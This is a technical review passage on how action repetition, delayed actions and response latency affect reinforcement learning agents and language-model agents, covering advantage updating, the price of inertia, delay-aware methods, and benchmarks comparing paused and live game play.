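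A designer can also shorten the horizon by lowering $\gamma$. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues compared this with repeating actions on Acrobot, a simulated double pendulum whose tip has to swing above a certain height. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.99 cut the time to finish from about 107 steps to 96. Repeating each action five times with $\gamma$ left at 1 worked better, so the shorter horizon probably isn't the only benefit of repetition.

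### Why short actions are hard to compare

Many learning agents choose actions by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward they can expect if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and act well afterwards. The estimates are useful only if the agent can tell which is highest, and this becomes harder as actions get shorter.

Let each action last $\delta t$ seconds and earn reward at the rate $r(s,a)$, while the state changes at the rate $F(s,a)$. Let $V(s)$ be the reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. Then

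$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta t + \gamma^{\delta t}\,V(s'), \qquad s' \approx s + F(s,a)\,\delta t .$$

If $V$ is smooth, $V(s')$ is approximately $V(s) + \nabla V(s)\cdot F(s,a)\,\delta t$, where $\nabla V$ is the slope of $V$. For a small $\delta t$ the discount barely changes this term. Subtracting the values of two actions $a$ and $b$ removes $V(s)$ and leaves

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b) \approx \delta t\,\Big[r(s,a)-r(s,b)+\nabla V(s)\cdot\big(F(s,a)-F(s,b)\big)\Big].$$

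The bracket does not depend on $\delta t$, so the gap between the two actions' values shrinks in proportion to the time step. The values stay about the same size because each includes rewards from the whole future.

Suppose one action is better than another by 6 points per second. The gap per decision is 0.4 points at 15 decisions a second and 0.1 at 60. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.15, the agent always ranks the two correctly at 15 decisions a second but may choose the worse one at 60. Repeating each action four times at the higher rate restores the 0.4-point gap.

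Baird (1993) demonstrated the effect in *Advantage Updating*, long before DQN. He used a system whose state is a single number and whose command sets how fast that number changes, with penalties for distance from zero and for speed. He counted the steps agents needed to learn the best rule to three decimal places, both with Q-learning, which estimates $Q$ directly, and with his own method.

| Time step | Steps needed by Q-learning | Steps needed by advantage updating |
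|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |

Baird drew the state at random before every step, so poor exploration cannot explain why Q-learning slowed down. His own method learns $V$ separately, along with an *advantage*, which is the gap divided by the time step:

$$A(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\delta t}.$$

The advantage stays the same size no matter how short the action is. In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Baird and Klopf later found the same contrast in a simulated pursuit, where only advantage updating still converged when the time steps were small.

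Tallec and colleagues adapted the idea to deep neural networks. Their agent learns $V$ and $A$ with separate networks, at learning rates proportional to $\delta t$. It explores with noise that drifts gradually instead of changing independently at every step. The agent learned reasonably well at all the time steps they tried on a simulated pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". A standard method, DDPG, performed worse or less reliably on several tasks as the steps shrank. The new method's performance also depended on the time step on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

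In these experiments, the agent did not need to act slowly to control the plant well. If a different learning rule can work with short actions, repeating actions helped partly because it compensated for a weakness in the old rule.

The proof that the gap shrinks requires $V$ to be smooth, but Tallec and colleagues note that $V$ can jump at a boundary between states with different outcomes. At the edge of a cliff, or at the point of no return described earlier, a very short action can determine the outcome, so the gap stays large however small $\delta t$ is. This exception matters for safety because an action that lasts too long is also most dangerous at these boundaries.

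### The price of one more repetition

An agent that repeats its actions gives up chances to correct them. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues measure the cost by what they call the *price of inertia*. It is the most an agent can lose, in any state and with any action, by taking the action twice instead of once before it goes on to act perfectly:

$$\Delta = \max_{s,a}\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,aa)\big],$$

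where the asterisk means that all later actions are the best possible. On an empty road, steering straight for another tenth of a second costs almost nothing. If every action can be undone and its effects are certain, $\Delta$ is at most four times the largest reward for a single step. If the extra repetition leads into a pit, $\Delta$ is as large as the penalty for falling in.

They prove that the best agent with $d$ repeats loses at most

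$$\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma^d}$$

compared with the best agent that can change its action at every step. The second fraction is close to $(d-1)/d$, the share of steps on which the agent merely repeats itself. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is about $50\Delta$ for two repeats, $75\Delta$ for four and $97\Delta$ for 32. Usually the loss is much smaller, because few states are as unforgiving as the worst one, though Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also construct a task in which it reaches the limit.

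Repeating an action for longer increases the loss from late corrections but reduces the loss from wrong estimates. An intermediate repeat length is likely to be best when the agent's estimates are poor and the price of inertia, meaning the loss from repeating an action instead of choosing a new one, is low. As the estimates improve, the benefit of repeating disappears, but the loss from late corrections remains.

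Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested repeated actions in a grid with pits. They varied the penalty for falling into a pit, which gave prices of inertia of about 2, 10 and 55. At every penalty, they calculated that the best possible result became worse with longer repeats. But agents that had to learn the grid and could not tell certain neighbouring cells apart did best when they repeated their actions.

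One experiment used simulated robot soccer, in which two attackers played against a goalkeeper and one learning defender. The defender had four commands: mark a player, reduce the angle to the goal, go to the ball, or defend the goal. It received a single reward at the end if no goal had been scored. When it did not repeat its commands, this reward came after about 100 decisions on average.

A soccer defender trained by reinforcement learning did only slightly better than random when it chose a new command at every step. When it repeated each command 32 times, it outperformed a defender from Helios, the team that won RoboCup in 2010 and 2012. Repetition also helped without any learning. A defender that chose commands at random prevented a goal in 10 percent of episodes without repetition and in 15 percent when it repeated each command 128 times.

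Commands such as "go to the ball" are unusually safe to repeat because the underlying software can keep adjusting the player's path as the ball moves. This resembles a slow supervisor setting targets for a fast controller. Holding a fixed motor force for 32 steps would be a much harsher test of repeating actions.

### Walking, balancing and lost data

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated bodies to walk or run with different action-repeat settings. The two-legged Walker and one-legged Hopper did best with no repetition, and Reda and colleagues suspect that even more frequent decisions might have helped them. The four-legged Ant did best with repeats of two and the Humanoid with three or four. The setting made little difference for HalfCheetah.

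The Humanoid benefited from repetition even though it falls over easily, so poor balance alone does not seem enough to explain the results for Walker and Hopper. At 60 steps a second, holding each action for four steps still gave the Humanoid a new decision every 67 milliseconds. An upright pendulum one metre long doubles its lean in about 0.22 seconds, so even the longest of the best-performing repeats was well within the stability limits given earlier. The controllers for all of these bodies made decisions far faster than a language model could.

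The agents also updated their networks once per decision, so an agent that held each action for four steps made a quarter as many updates per second of experience. Less training may explain some of the damage that Reda and colleagues attribute to slow control.

Hashimoto and Tsuruoka studied a related problem. When an agent repeats an action eight times, the usual methods store only the states at which it made a decision and discard the seven in between. To use these skipped states, they start an eight-step window at one of them, so that the window spans two decisions, and treat the agent as having taken the average of its actions throughout the window. If it steered fully right (+1) for the first three steps and fully left (−1) for the other five, this average, called the *pseudo-action*, is −0.25.

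Every agent received 400,000 steps of experience. Under the standard method, agents that repeated each action eight times generally did much worse than those that repeated it four times, and they failed completely at swinging up a pendulum. With pseudo-actions, the results for eight repeats improved, while those for four were mostly unchanged. Long repeats can therefore lower scores by reducing the available data as well as by reducing control. Even with pseudo-actions, repetition did not help on the pendulum task, but it did help on CarRacing, Breakout and Freeway.

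Breakout was one of the games in which Braylan and colleagues' agents did best without repeating actions. The results are compatible because the shortest skip Braylan and colleagues tried was 20 frames, or a third of a second. An agent in Breakout can benefit from repeating actions for a few frames and still play poorly when each repeat lasts that long.

Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020), in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, removed the differences in data altogether. For each task they recorded experience at the fastest rate and let their algorithm learn a separate policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each repeat length from the same recording. Exploration could not affect the comparison either. In their results, higher scores are better:

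| Task | No repeat | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole on a cart) | 169.9 | 176.5 | 239.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | −116.7 | −113.1 | −153.8 | −283.1 | −338.9 |
| Acrobot | −89.2 | −82.5 | −83.4 | −122.8 | −266.2 |
| LunarLander | −165.8 | −12.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −44.1 |
| MountainCar (rock a weak car up a hill) | −111.1 | −103.6 | −97.2 | −93.6 | −94.4 |
| Walker | 61.6 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 80.8 | 102.1 |

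On Cartpole, the agent performed best when it repeated each action for four steps. At eight steps its performance collapsed, apparently because the pole fell almost at once. A designer who had tested only one, two and four steps would have had no warning of this failure. On MountainCar, where there is nothing to balance, performance improved up to 32 steps and was worse at 64.

Metelli and colleagues' agents did best on Walker with repeats of 16, the opposite of what Reda and colleagues found. They learned from a fixed recording, whereas Reda and colleagues' agents learned from the results of practising with their current policy. The theory of Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues suggests that a weak learner may gain more from clearer differences between actions than it loses in control, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

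Metelli and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the loss from repeating actions. The bound is small if the state changes slowly and the policy chooses similar actions in similar states, because an action that is right now will then be nearly right a moment later. An agent with only two commands breaks the second condition wherever it switches between them, because two almost identical states can require opposite commands. The bound therefore does not guarantee a small loss near those switches.

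### Choosing how long to commit

Repeating every action a fixed number of times treats safe and dangerous states alike, so several methods let the agent choose a duration along with each action. In FiGAR, published by Sharma and colleagues in 2017, one network selects the action and another selects how many times to repeat it. Sabbioni and colleagues explain that FiGAR's choice of duration depends only on the state, while in TempoRL, a 2021 method by Biedenkapp and colleagues, it also depends on the chosen action. A TempoRL agent can therefore hold a harmless action for longer than a risky one in the same state.

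Letting the agent choose how long to repeat each action makes learning harder, since it has to evaluate every combination of action and duration. In robot soccer, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested a version of FiGAR with seven durations from 1 to 64 steps. After 50,000 episodes, it still performed much worse than the defender with a fixed repeat of 32 steps. A simpler program that tried a different fixed repeat in each episode soon settled on a repeat of 31 steps.

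Sabbioni and colleagues reduce the burden by having the agent learn about many durations from each action. If the agent holds an action for five steps, the recording also contains shorter holds, which the agent can evaluate separately. To evaluate a hold of eight steps, it takes the five it has observed and adds its current estimate for holding the action three steps longer. On MountainCar, their method found the best solution, which TempoRL and DQN did not. It also learned faster in five of six Atari games.

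The exception was Seaquest, where ordinary DQN clearly did better. Sabbioni and colleagues suggest that an agent committed to shooting has to stay still and may hit nothing for a long time. In the same game, Braylan and colleagues' evolved agents did best when they held each action for three seconds, so a result about repetition may not carry over to another learning method, even within one game.

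Raising the maximum hold from 4 to 8 steps sped up learning, but raising it to 16 worsened results on two of the four grids, probably because agents got stuck or fell into holes on grids with many obstacles. Choosing the duration makes learning easier, but Sabbioni and colleagues prove that it never raises the best achievable reward, since an agent that decides at every step can always repeat the same action.

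In all these methods, the agent cannot choose a new action during a hold. Park, Kim and Kim proposed a safer rule in 2021. As Sabbioni and colleagues describe it, the agent repeats an action until the state has moved more than a set distance, then decides again. An action can last a long time when the controlled system is barely moving, but a sudden disturbance ends it early.

The rule requires monitoring the plant during the hold, which an ordinary program can do with little computation. But if the agent's next decision takes time, the threshold must leave room for the plant to move further. The earlier plant has a doubling time of 2 seconds and a point of no return at 1 metre. If the program sets the command to zero as soon as the threshold is crossed, an agent that decides in half a second can recover with a threshold below 84 centimetres. An agent that needs 8.8 seconds requires a threshold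 below 4.7 centimetres, even if no further disturbance arrives. If the old command instead stays in force and pushes the wrong way, the 8.8-second agent cannot guarantee recovery at any threshold.

### Long holds and slow decisions

The environments in all these experiments paused while the agent computed. When the Seaquest agent chose an action for the next three seconds, it used the current frame, so it was acting on information at most three seconds old. A language model that takes three seconds to answer and makes one decision at a time would be acting on information up to six seconds old.

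For an unstable plant, acting late differs in kind from repeating an action, because the limit of one doubling time applies to a sequential agent with a fixed gain but not to one that acts on fresh observations. Good results with long repeats therefore don't show that an agent can take equally long to think, which has to be tested with experiments on late actions.

Failures in action-repeat experiments carry over to slow agents better than successes do. If the best policy for a plant fails when it holds each action for eight steps, an agent that holds the same actions for as long and also responds eight steps late is unlikely to succeed, because its information is older. Testing different repeat lengths while the environment pauses for the agent to choose each action can therefore rule out a slow agent easily, provided that the failure comes from the hold and not from poor training.

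Repeating actions helps mostly during training. A language model with fixed weights no longer explores to improve its estimates, and it does not need to trace rewards back through a long series of decisions. Repeating actions would still save computation, but the model would suffer the full harm of correcting mistakes late. If developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on long tasks, making fewer and larger decisions might help it as it helped the soccer defender, but none of these experiments used a language model.

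The small difference in value between short actions may also matter after training. A model that reconsiders an hour-long plan every few seconds is comparing options that differ very little before the next check. Since the same prompt can produce different answers, the model might switch back and forth for no good reason. Making it keep each choice for a minimum time would prevent this, but it would also react more slowly to real changes.

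Nearly all the results are also average or best rewards, which can improve while safety gets worse. Suppose repeating each action for longer earns 10 more points per episode but adds a 1 percent chance of a crash that loses 500 points. The average score rises by 5 points despite the extra crashes. The grid with pits includes such accidents, but only as penalties that an agent can offset by reaching the goal sooner.

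The price of inertia is probably the most useful idea for a designer of language model agents, because it does not depend on how the agent learned. For every command, the designer can ask what would be lost if it stayed in force for one more interval. Repeating a read-only database query wastes a little time, but removing another server from a cluster with none to spare can cause an outage, so such a command should expire unless the agent renews it.

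## Reinforcement learning experiments on late actions

When the environment keeps changing while a reinforcement learning agent chooses an action, the agent can compensate for much of the delay if the delay is known and the environment is predictable. An agent built on a language model often has neither advantage.

### Adding the pending actions to the state

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so an agent that sees the present state needs no memory. A delay breaks this assumption, because the best action also depends on commands the agent has issued that have not yet taken effect.

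Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, showed how to turn the delayed problem back into an ordinary one that differs only in its number of states. For a constant delay of $m$ steps, the enlarged state is

$$x_t = (s_t,\; a_{t-m},\; \dots,\; a_{t-1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the latest observation and the rest are the pending actions. At each step the oldest pending action takes effect, the others move up, and the new choice joins the end of the queue. It makes no difference whether the delay comes from observing, computing or acting. As *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains, only the total matters for the decision, and that total is the action age.

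Suppose an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid, and each move takes effect five steps late. The agent sees itself in column 3, row 3, with the moves right, right, up, up and left pending. Its next choice will take effect in column 4, row 5, so if the goal is in column 4, row 6, it should choose "up". If all five pending moves were "right", it would be in column 8 by then and should turn back.

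There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible queues for each cell, so the enlarged problem has 102,400 states where the original had 100. With a delay of 15 steps, it has more than 100 billion, and an agent that learns the value of each state separately cannot visit them all. Most of these distinctions are unnecessary, because on an open grid the 1,024 queues lead to only 36 different cells, and an agent that knows how moves work could calculate which one.

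The queue adds only a few inputs to a neural network, which does not need a separate entry for each state but still has to learn what the combinations mean. *At Human Speed* (2018) gave agents the queue in six Atari games and delayed their actions by up to five decisions, or 333 milliseconds. Scores fell significantly as the delay grew in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where the results were mixed.

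### One step late

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied the shortest delay of this kind. Their agent has exactly one step to choose an action, while its previous choice controls the plant. This is the sequential agent from the earlier sections, with a step as long as its response latency.

They began with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. When actions are one step late, a new choice affects neither the immediate reward nor the next observation, so the critic needs two updates to connect it with its effect. Ramstedt and Pal's own method, Real-Time Actor-Critic (RTAC), uses the fact that today's choice is certain to be tomorrow's pending action. Its critic values the observation and the pending action together:

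$$v(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $a_t$ is already in force and $a_{t+1}$ is the new choice.

On simulated robots, SAC did worse with the delay than without it. RTAC learned faster than the delayed SAC and reached higher scores. It also outperformed SAC without the delay in four of six robot tasks, including the two hardest, and in two driving tasks in which the agent saw the road through a camera.

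Ramstedt and Pal suggest that RTAC outperformed SAC because it could merge its two networks into one, which SAC's design does not allow. The delay itself did not help. The experiment shows that a better learning method can outweigh a one-step delay, but a step in these simulations is a small fraction of a second.

### Simulating the delay

With longer delays, a learning agent can predict the state in which its action will take effect, as a linear controller can. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, built an agent called Delayed-Q that works this way. It learns a model $f$ that predicts one step ahead and applies it once for each pending action:

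$$\hat s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_{t-m}), \quad \dots, \quad \hat s_{t+m} = f(\hat s_{t+m-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The agent then picks the best action for the predicted state $\hat s_{t+m}$. In training, it pairs each action with the state in which the action took effect, so it learns the same values as an agent without delay, and the number of states does not grow.

Derman and colleagues compared Delayed-Q with an agent that received the queue as an input and one that ignored the delay. They used a maze, two balancing and swinging tasks, noisy versions of all three, and eight Atari games, with delays of 5, 15 and 25 steps. Delayed-Q scored highest in 39 of the 42 tests, and the three exceptions were all Atari games at the shortest delay. In this selection of their results, higher scores are better, and the maximum for Cartpole is 500:

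| Task | Delay in steps | Simulates forward | Receives the queue | Ignores the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 489 | 453 | 27 |
| | 15 | 414 | 192 | 30 |
| | 25 | 324 | 41 | 41 |
| Noisy Cartpole | 5 | 435 | 379 | 26 |
| | 15 | 251 | 129 | 30 |
| | 25 | 60 | 36 | 40 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5 | 1,354 | 1,083 | 1,319 |
| | 15 | 1,034 | 691 | 701 |
| | 25 | 959 | 450 | 612 |

The Cartpole scores are the number of steps the pole stayed up. The pole falls within about ten steps if the first actions are random, so Derman and colleagues filled the initial queue with good actions from an agent trained without delay. At a delay of 25, that agent therefore chose the actions for 25 of the two weaker agents' 41 steps.

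In the maze, the amount of training needed grew exponentially with the delay for the agent with the queue, but linearly for Delayed-Q. Beyond a delay of 15, the table of values for the enlarged states no longer fitted in memory.

Because Delayed-Q's model predicts one step at a time, an agent trained at a delay of 10 could also work at any delay from 5 to 15, and it did better when the delay was shorter than in training. In the Atari games, however, Derman and colleagues used the game simulator itself instead of a learned model, and few agents outside a game have a copy of their environment that they can run ahead.

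In the game Frostbite, remembering old observations did not make up for lacking the queue. An agent with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier screens but had no information about the delay, did no better than the agent that ignored the delay. A language model agent's prompt should therefore list the commands whose effects are not yet visible, as well as the history of screenshots. A model that treats an old screenshot as current is like the agent in the last column. *CALF* (2026), which trains agents for unreliable networks, says that latency has consistently been found to severely harm agents that were not trained with it.

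### Changes no agent can predict

The noise in Cartpole, small random changes to the masses, lowered Delayed-Q's score by 11 percent at a delay of 5 and by 81 percent at a delay of 25. A plant with only two states, also from Derman and colleagues, shows why noise and delay make each other worse. At every step it switches to the other state with probability $p$, whatever the agent does. The agent earns a point if its action matches the state in which the action takes effect. If $p$ is at least one half, the best possible agent succeeds in a fraction

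$$\frac{1+(2p-1)^m}{2}$$

of all steps. If the plant always switches ($p = 1$), the agent is always right at any delay. At $p = 0.99$ it is right 95 percent of the time with a delay of 5 steps and 80 percent with a delay of 25. At $p = 0.9$ these figures fall to 66 and 50 percent, and 50 percent is no better than tossing a coin.

A single prediction can also mislead when two different outcomes are likely. Derman and colleagues give the example of a drifting object that will end up either far to the left or far to the right. The average prediction puts it in the middle, where it almost certainly won't be, and an action that suits the middle is wrong in both cases.

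### Many copies, equally old actions

Riemer and colleagues, whose staggered copies appeared in the first section, measure the effect of slowness as *regret*, the reward lost compared with an ideal agent that acts at every frame without delay. They divide it into three parts:

$$\text{regret} = \text{learning} + \text{inaction} + \text{delay}.$$

The learning part is the loss from exploring, which occurs even when the environment pauses. The inaction part is the loss from frames in which the agent has no new action and a default action is used. The delay part is the loss from acting on an old state.

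The largest model tested, with a billion parameters, acted 596 frames late on a simulated Game Boy. This is about 10 seconds, close to the 8.8 seconds calculated earlier for GPT-6 Astra. A single copy would leave the default in effect for 595 of every 596 frames. About 600 staggered copies could supply an action at every frame, but each action would still be based on a screen 596 frames old.

The delay part depends on how predictable the environment is. Let $q$ be the probability of the likeliest next state in the situation that is hardest to predict, and let $k$ be the number of frames that pass during the computation. In the worst case, the loss per decision is at least proportional to

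$$1 - q^{k}.$$

A plant with very many states, each requiring a different action, illustrates this. In each frame, it stays in its present state with probability $q$ and otherwise jumps to a random one. With a delay of $k = 596$ frames, the agent acts wrongly 6 percent of the time if $q$ is 0.9999, 45 percent if $q$ is 0.999 and more than 99 percent if $q$ is 0.99. A larger model cannot reduce these errors by reasoning better, because the jump happens after its observation. Changes that do not alter the best action, such as a flickering background, do no harm.

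In Tetris, sequential agents with a million or more parameters did no better than random play, while staggered agents still scored much higher even with a billion. In the role-playing game Pokémon Blue, which mostly waits for the player, a staggered agent with 100 million parameters won battles faster than a sequential one that acted every 70 frames. The two made similar progress per action, so the gain came from acting more often.

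In Atari games, the effect of delay depended on how predictable the game was. In Krull, staggered agents exceeded human scores despite significant delay. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, human-level play was very hard even with a delay of three frames, or a twentieth of a second.

For Tetris and Atari, Riemer and colleagues trained small networks with the delays that larger ones would have had. The experiments measure what a large model loses by being slow but not what it might gain by making better decisions. The agents also played Tetris and Pokémon far below human level, and Riemer and colleagues expect that more skilled play would suffer more from delay.

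Staggering causes another problem for agents that issue commands with lasting effects. Riemer and colleagues point out that their copies cannot use the enlarged state, because when a copy starts computing, the other copies haven't chosen their actions yet. Suppose a cluster is four machines short, and four copies of an agent observe it one second apart, each taking four seconds to act. All four see the same shortage, and each orders four machines, so the cluster gets 16. If the copies instead command a total, such as "run ten machines", repeating the command adds no extra machines.

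### Delays that vary

In their experiments, Riemer and colleagues used a version of staggering that keeps actions evenly spaced by holding every answer until the longest computation time so far has passed. Other programs for random delays use a similar buffer. The delay becomes constant, so the agent knows when each action will take effect, but every action is as late as the slowest so far. This would work poorly for a language model that takes between 3 and 200 seconds to answer, because after one 200-second answer, even a 3-second answer would be held for 200 seconds.

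Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, avoid the wait by having the agent prepare for several arrival times. Each message contains a table of actions. If a message arrives after three steps, a program next to the controlled system starts with the first action in the third row and continues along that row until a newer message arrives. The program discards messages that arrive out of order, so an old message cannot replace a newer one.

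Wikman and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots, using both artificial delays and delays recorded on a WiFi network. It scored higher than earlier methods on every benchmark but one, where the difference was within the normal variation. The method works best when delays resemble the ones just before them, as they often do when a server is busy. A language model could write such a table too, but at 20 tokens per command and 48 tokens per second, preparing for five arrival times instead of one would add about 1.7 seconds.

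In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) improved agents' predictions by training them to model how the effects of an action spread through the controlled system. These agents outperformed earlier methods on simulated control tasks with random delays.

The experiments above impose the delay on the agent, but *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose it. The agent's planner searches through possible future moves and finds better ones the longer it runs. A small network, the *gate*, sets the planner's running time to one, two, three or four frames, depending on the situation. Until the planner finishes, a *reflex* network that needs only about 2 milliseconds picks the actions. The planner includes these actions in its search, so its plan fits the state in which the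 plan will take effect.

Muppidi and colleagues explain that the enlarged state is awkward here because the queue's length would change with every decision and the agent keeps acting while it plans. They instead treat each period of planning, including its reflex actions, as one long action. In real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, and in Hex and Go with a running clock, the gate did better than any fixed planning time. It also worked without retraining when the game and the agent ran on separate processors that did not wait for each other.

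### Thinking time that depends on the problem

Choosing when to think is close to what a language model with adjustable reasoning needs to do. Unlike such a model, however, Muppidi and colleagues' planner has a running time fixed in advance, at about a ninth of a second per frame, and has a usable answer whenever it stops.

A language model's running time depends on the problem and can also vary between attempts at the same problem. *InftyThink+* (2026) reports that a reasoning model took an average of 49 seconds on problems from MATH500, a set of mathematics questions, and 134 seconds on the harder competition problems of AIME25, with some answers taking far longer. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 may reason briefly about a problem on one attempt and at length on the next.

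This matters because Riemer and colleagues assume that computation time is independent of the state. Suppose an agent spends half its time in calm situations, where the right action has a 99 percent chance of staying the same from one second to the next, and half in hectic ones, where that chance is 90 percent. Half of its decisions take 2 seconds and the rest take 20. If the slow decisions are spread randomly across both kinds of situation, the formula $1-q^k$ gives about 32 percent of actions coming too late. If the slow decisions all occur in hectic situations, this rises to about 45 percent, although the average latency is the same.

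A program can cut the model off at a deadline, but a model that is still reasoning may not have written a command. One remedy is to have it write a provisional command first and revise it afterwards. The provisional command serves as the reflex action, so the plant depends on its quality until the model finishes reasoning.

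## Language models tested in environments that do not pause

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested language models on the same tasks, mostly in video games, with the clock paused and with it running. In each comparison, the most capable models lost more than half of their score when the clock kept running.

### The same games, paused and live

RealtimeBench, a test by Pan and colleagues, has 180 tasks, 30 in each of six games, and the models receive the state of the game as text. A model's score is its furthest progress in a game as a percentage of a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. Realtime-Bench, by Tang and colleagues, is a different test.

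The main comparison is between GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning effort, which averaged 19 seconds per response, and Jev, which averaged 0.52 seconds. Jev is a *decision model*, which rates a list of given options and writes no text. Both played ten test tasks per game on four clocks, three of which appear here.

| Game | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live | Jev, double speed |
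|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 4.9 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was better at every paused game except River, but worse at every live game. Its live Snake score amounts to one piece of food in ten games. In Tetris, its median response took 31 seconds. Even at the slowest setting, a piece falls through a standard 20-row board in 9 seconds, so about three pieces landed during a median response.

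In Snake, the snake moves every 0.667 seconds. In the episode described in the first section, a response that took 0.824 seconds, only 0.157 seconds longer than that interval, led the snake into a fatal turn. GPT-6.1 Sol's median response time in this game was 14 seconds, or 21 moves. Jev's median was 0.33 seconds, and 95 percent of its responses took no more than 0.44 seconds, so it nearly always answered before the next move.

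At one and a half times the speed, the moves are 444 milliseconds apart, and Jev's score fell from 15.0 to 2.5. If its latency stayed the same, about one response in twenty missed its move. Rare late responses can lower the score this much because a game contains many decisions. If one response in twenty is late and each late one is fatal, a snake has a 36 percent chance ($0.95^{20}$) of surviving 20 decisions. At double speed, about half the responses would have been late at the same latency.

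Jev's score in Bird did not fall when the game ran without pausing, and it rose slightly, to 7.7, at one and a half times the speed. Pan and colleagues suggest that the interface may explain this, since it carries out the flap schedules described earlier while the model computes.

However, the scores are weak evidence for this explanation. Jev's 7 points correspond to fewer than two pipes out of 25, so its score could not fall much. GPT-6.1 Sol used the same schedules, and its score fell from 33.2 to 2.0 with a median response time of 5.5 seconds. A schedule probably helps only until the situation it was made for changes. Pan and colleagues did not test the interface separately, which would require a version of Bird in which each choice controls a single flap.

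### Speed without good decisions

Pan and colleagues ran 13 models on the live clock, and speed alone did not determine their scores. Ten were decision models with average latencies below one second, and they scored between 1.7 and 16.6. The fastest, JevK5 4B, averaged 0.25 seconds and scored 7.4. The two highest scorers, StartLux 27B and Clef 27B, averaged 0.82 and 0.65 seconds and were among the three slowest of the ten.

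The other three models write text. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed took 1.6 seconds and scored 6.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 7.7 seconds and scored 2.4, and GPT-6.1 Sol came last. In these games, responding within about a second seems necessary for a good score but far from sufficient.

An average over six games also does not show the differences between them. StartLux 27B was the best model in Tetris and Temple, where its median response took less than half a second. In Snake it took 0.86 seconds, longer than the interval between moves, and scored only 2.4. MiMo's median in Mario was 0.88 seconds, but one response in twenty took more than 13.6 seconds.

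Tang and colleagues used 20 games and 30 web tasks to measure the latency of models that see screenshots instead of text. The table gives averages over three live runs, at low and high reasoning effort for models that have both settings.

| Model | Latency, low / high effort | Tasks completed, low / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3 s / 4.0 s | 42% / 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.7 s / 3.4 s | 27% / 25% |
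| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 s / 5.7 s | 18% / 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.5 s / 6.5 s | 16% / 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7 s / 5.2 s | 15% / 13% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.6 s / 2.2 s | 15% / 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 3.3 s / 4.3 s | 13% / 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.0 s / 7.2 s | 13% / 7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.4 s / 3.5 s | 9% / 10% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 1.1 s | 9% |

GPT-6 Astra responded in 4.0 seconds, less than half the 8.8 seconds calculated earlier for a 50,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer. It completed far more tasks than GPT-Realtime-2, a model built for quick conversation that took about half as long to respond.

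Tang and colleagues had 27 people attempt the same tasks. The participants acted every 0.87 seconds on average and completed 72 percent of the games, compared with 32 percent for the best agent. But they completed only 7 percent of the web tasks, compared with 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because they needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules after the clock started.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, varied speed in smaller steps. They calculated some layers of a model with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which makes the model faster but less accurate. In the fighting game Street Fighter, versions of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 played against the ordinary 16-bit version:

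| Share of layers at 4 bits | Latency | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0% |

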